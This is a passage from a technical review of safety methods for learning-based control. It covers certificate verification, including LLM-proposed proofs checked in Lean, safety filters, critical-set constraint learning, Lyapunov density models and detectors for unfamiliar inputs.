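A reported proof may also be weaker than it looks. Solvers often have trouble close to the target, where V and its change both approach zero, so many tools leave out a small area there or accept a numerical tolerance. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) rechecked certificates from five such tools without these allowances. The tools had verified 19 of 51 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those 19 certificates passed the recheck. For a levitated iron ball with three state variables, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) closed the gap near the target by combining a solver's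 proof for most of the region with a standard linear analysis of the remaining area.

Cao and colleagues also used a language model to propose certificates and, where needed, controllers. Conventional solvers checked most of the conditions, and the model wrote proofs of the rest for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The system verified 81 of 105 test problems in a 2.5-hour run. Its controllers are short formulas, so the result does not show that the method can handle large neural networks.

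More computing power and better bounds should extend these limits, but according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, verification will probably still become intractable for plants with very many state variables. Better design can also help. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive away from the target by construction, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. Its method also extends the proven region beyond the states used in training without retraining the networks.

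### Overruling the learned controller

If a learned controller is too large to verify, engineers can put a *safety filter* between it and the plant. The filter passes on each command unless the command could lead to a state from which the plant cannot recover. In that case it substitutes a safe command, usually the one closest to the original.

In the opening example, the learned controller fails when it starts from 0.7. Suppose a filter uses the barrier function b = 1 − |x| and lets b fall by at most half per step. The filter allows the move from 0.7 to 0.8. At 0.8 it strengthens the command from −0.6 to −0.7, which takes the state to 0.9, and the next correction takes it to 0.95. The state keeps approaching 1 but never reaches it.

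This filter keeps the plant within its limits but does not bring it back to the target. It also depends on an exact model. If unexpected pushes of 0.1 act on the plant when its state is 0.95, even the strongest correction may not keep it within its limits. A filter that allowed for such pushes would have to keep the state within 0.9.

Schoellig and colleagues compare three kinds of filter. One looks up the safe set from a reachability analysis, and another uses a barrier function, as in the example. The third, a *predictive safety filter*, needs only a small safe set in advance, such as the states in which a drone hovers almost still. At every step, it looks for a short backup plan that begins with the learned controller's command and ends in that set. If no such plan exists, it changes the command as little as possible until one does. This moves most of the calculation from the design stage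 to operation, so the onboard computer has to be fast enough.

### Constraints that need not be accurate everywhere

Learning the safe commands for every state can take a lot of data. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, proved that a filter for one particular controller needs much less. It has to allow the safe command closest to the controller's own and forbid every unsafe command that is at least as close. They call these unsafe commands the *critical set*. Mistakes about other commands do no harm, because the filter would never choose them.

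For the same plant at x = 0.9, the learned controller sends −0.6. Commands of −0.8 or lower keep the state within 1, so −0.8 is the safe command nearest to −0.6. The critical set contains the commands between −0.8 and −0.4. A filter that misclassified +1 as safe would still pick −0.8, because +1 is farther from −0.6.

Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated hovering craft with a single state variable. After 196 samples, the learned constraint left out 43% of the truly safe combinations of state and command. But the filtered commands differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the command range on average and 10% at most. When the original controller sent random commands instead, every unsafe command was critical. The constraint then had to cover nearly everything, and after 197 samples it was off by 9%.

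The craft failed four times while learning its constraint, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in an aircraft. The critical set is also specific to one controller. After retraining, the new controller may send commands near parts of the constraint that did not need to be accurate for the old one.

### Staying near the data

A filter can also keep a controller close to its training data, where its outputs are most reliable. Rejecting commands that lead directly to rare states is not enough, because a common state can be one from which every continuation leads somewhere rare. A *Lyapunov density model* takes this into account. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, defines it as

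G(s, a) = max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}

where P is how common the state s and command a are in the data, s′ is the next state and a′ the next command. G is high when the data are sparse. Its value shows how sparse the data will become at the worst point of the run, even if every later command is the best available. If a command is common but all its continuations are a hundred times rarer, G reflects the rarer ones.

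The user sets the upper limit on G. In tests with a simulated hopping robot, a loose limit let the robot exploit errors in its model and fall over, a strict limit made it stand still, and a limit in between let it hop to its destination. On several simulated tasks, including control of blood glucose, this approach did better than looking only one step ahead. But Kang points out that the density model is learned, so it can be wrong in the unfamiliar states it is supposed to exclude. A weaker form of the guarantee still holds despite such errors.

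### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other systems only raise an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar, so that the car can slow down or a person can take over. They give each input a score and raise the alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation.

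| Alarm threshold | False alarms on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% |

Even a 0.13% false alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every 74 seconds in a machine that checks its inputs ten times a second, if the checks were independent. In practice, consecutive camera images are similar, so alarms tend to come in clusters. Requiring several alarms in a row removes some of the false ones but adds a delay.

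Developers can easily measure a detector's false alarms in ordinary driving, but its misses are harder to measure because someone has to supply the unfamiliar inputs. If the detector flags all 300 unfamiliar inputs in a test, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. That bound applies only to inputs like those 300, so a detector that flags every snowstorm in the test may still miss an aeroplane on the road.

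Unfamiliar inputs are also not necessarily dangerous. In the example with the assumed 0.8, a detector that raised an alarm outside the data would raise one at every state beyond r, although the plant safely returns from anywhere within 2.67r. Familiar states can become dangerous if the plant changes. If a heavier load raised the multiplier in the opening example from 2 to 3.2, a deviation of 0.1 would grow by 20% per step under the learned controller, although 0.1 lies in the middle of its data.

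A detector can still catch this last danger if the system compares predictions with results, as the drone of Fisac and colleagues did. The model predicts that the state will go from 0.1 to zero, but it goes to 0.12. This check responds to a change in the plant even when each reading looks normal. It takes at least one step to detect the change, so the plant must still be recoverable after that step.

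### Whether the assumptions hold

Engineers usually choose error-growth numbers, noise limits and kernels by judgement. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a generous error bound can shrink the safe set until the controller can hardly do its job, while a tight one may be wrong and void the guarantee. They argue that designers always know something about their machine and that data can correct the rest. Their system refits the kernel's settings with every new batch of measurements. This helps where the drone has flown, but settings that fit well there can still be wrong elsewhere. The online check is meant to catch such errors before they cause a crash.

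A proof may also concern a fitted model instead of the machine. In one problem set from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), verifiers must prove the stability of a simplified drone whose dynamics are a small neural network trained to approximate the usual equations. A successful proof applies to that network. To extend it to a real drone, an engineer can treat the largest difference between the network and the drone as a disturbance, which again requires bounding an error where there is no data.

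The verified controllers described above all receive the state as a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. A proof for a controller that works from camera images would have to cover every image the camera could record when the car is, say, 30 centimetres left of the lane's centre, in any light and traffic, and nobody knows how to define that set of images precisely.

Engineers can get around this by treating the vision system as a sensor with a limited error. Suppose the plant is x(next) = 2x + u and the controller sends −1.5 times its estimate of x. If the estimate is never off by more than 0.1, the state settles within 0.3 of zero, whatever the images look like. The proof is sound, but someone still has to show that the error never exceeds 0.1, and tests usually measure typical errors rather than the largest one.

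A safety filter needs a safe state to which it can bring the system. A drone can hover and a robot arm can stop, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight. A predictive filter permits a command only if it has a complete backup plan. A system that starts with such a plan will therefore always have one, as long as the model, the disturbance limits and the final safe set are correct.

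If they are wrong, the filter may find no permitted command. Schoellig and colleagues describe *soft constraints*, which let the plant break a limit at a high penalty so that the filter can always find some command. They recommend making the penalty steep enough that violations occur only when there is no alternative. The plant can then still behave sensibly in a situation its designers did not foresee, but the guarantee no longer holds in that situation.
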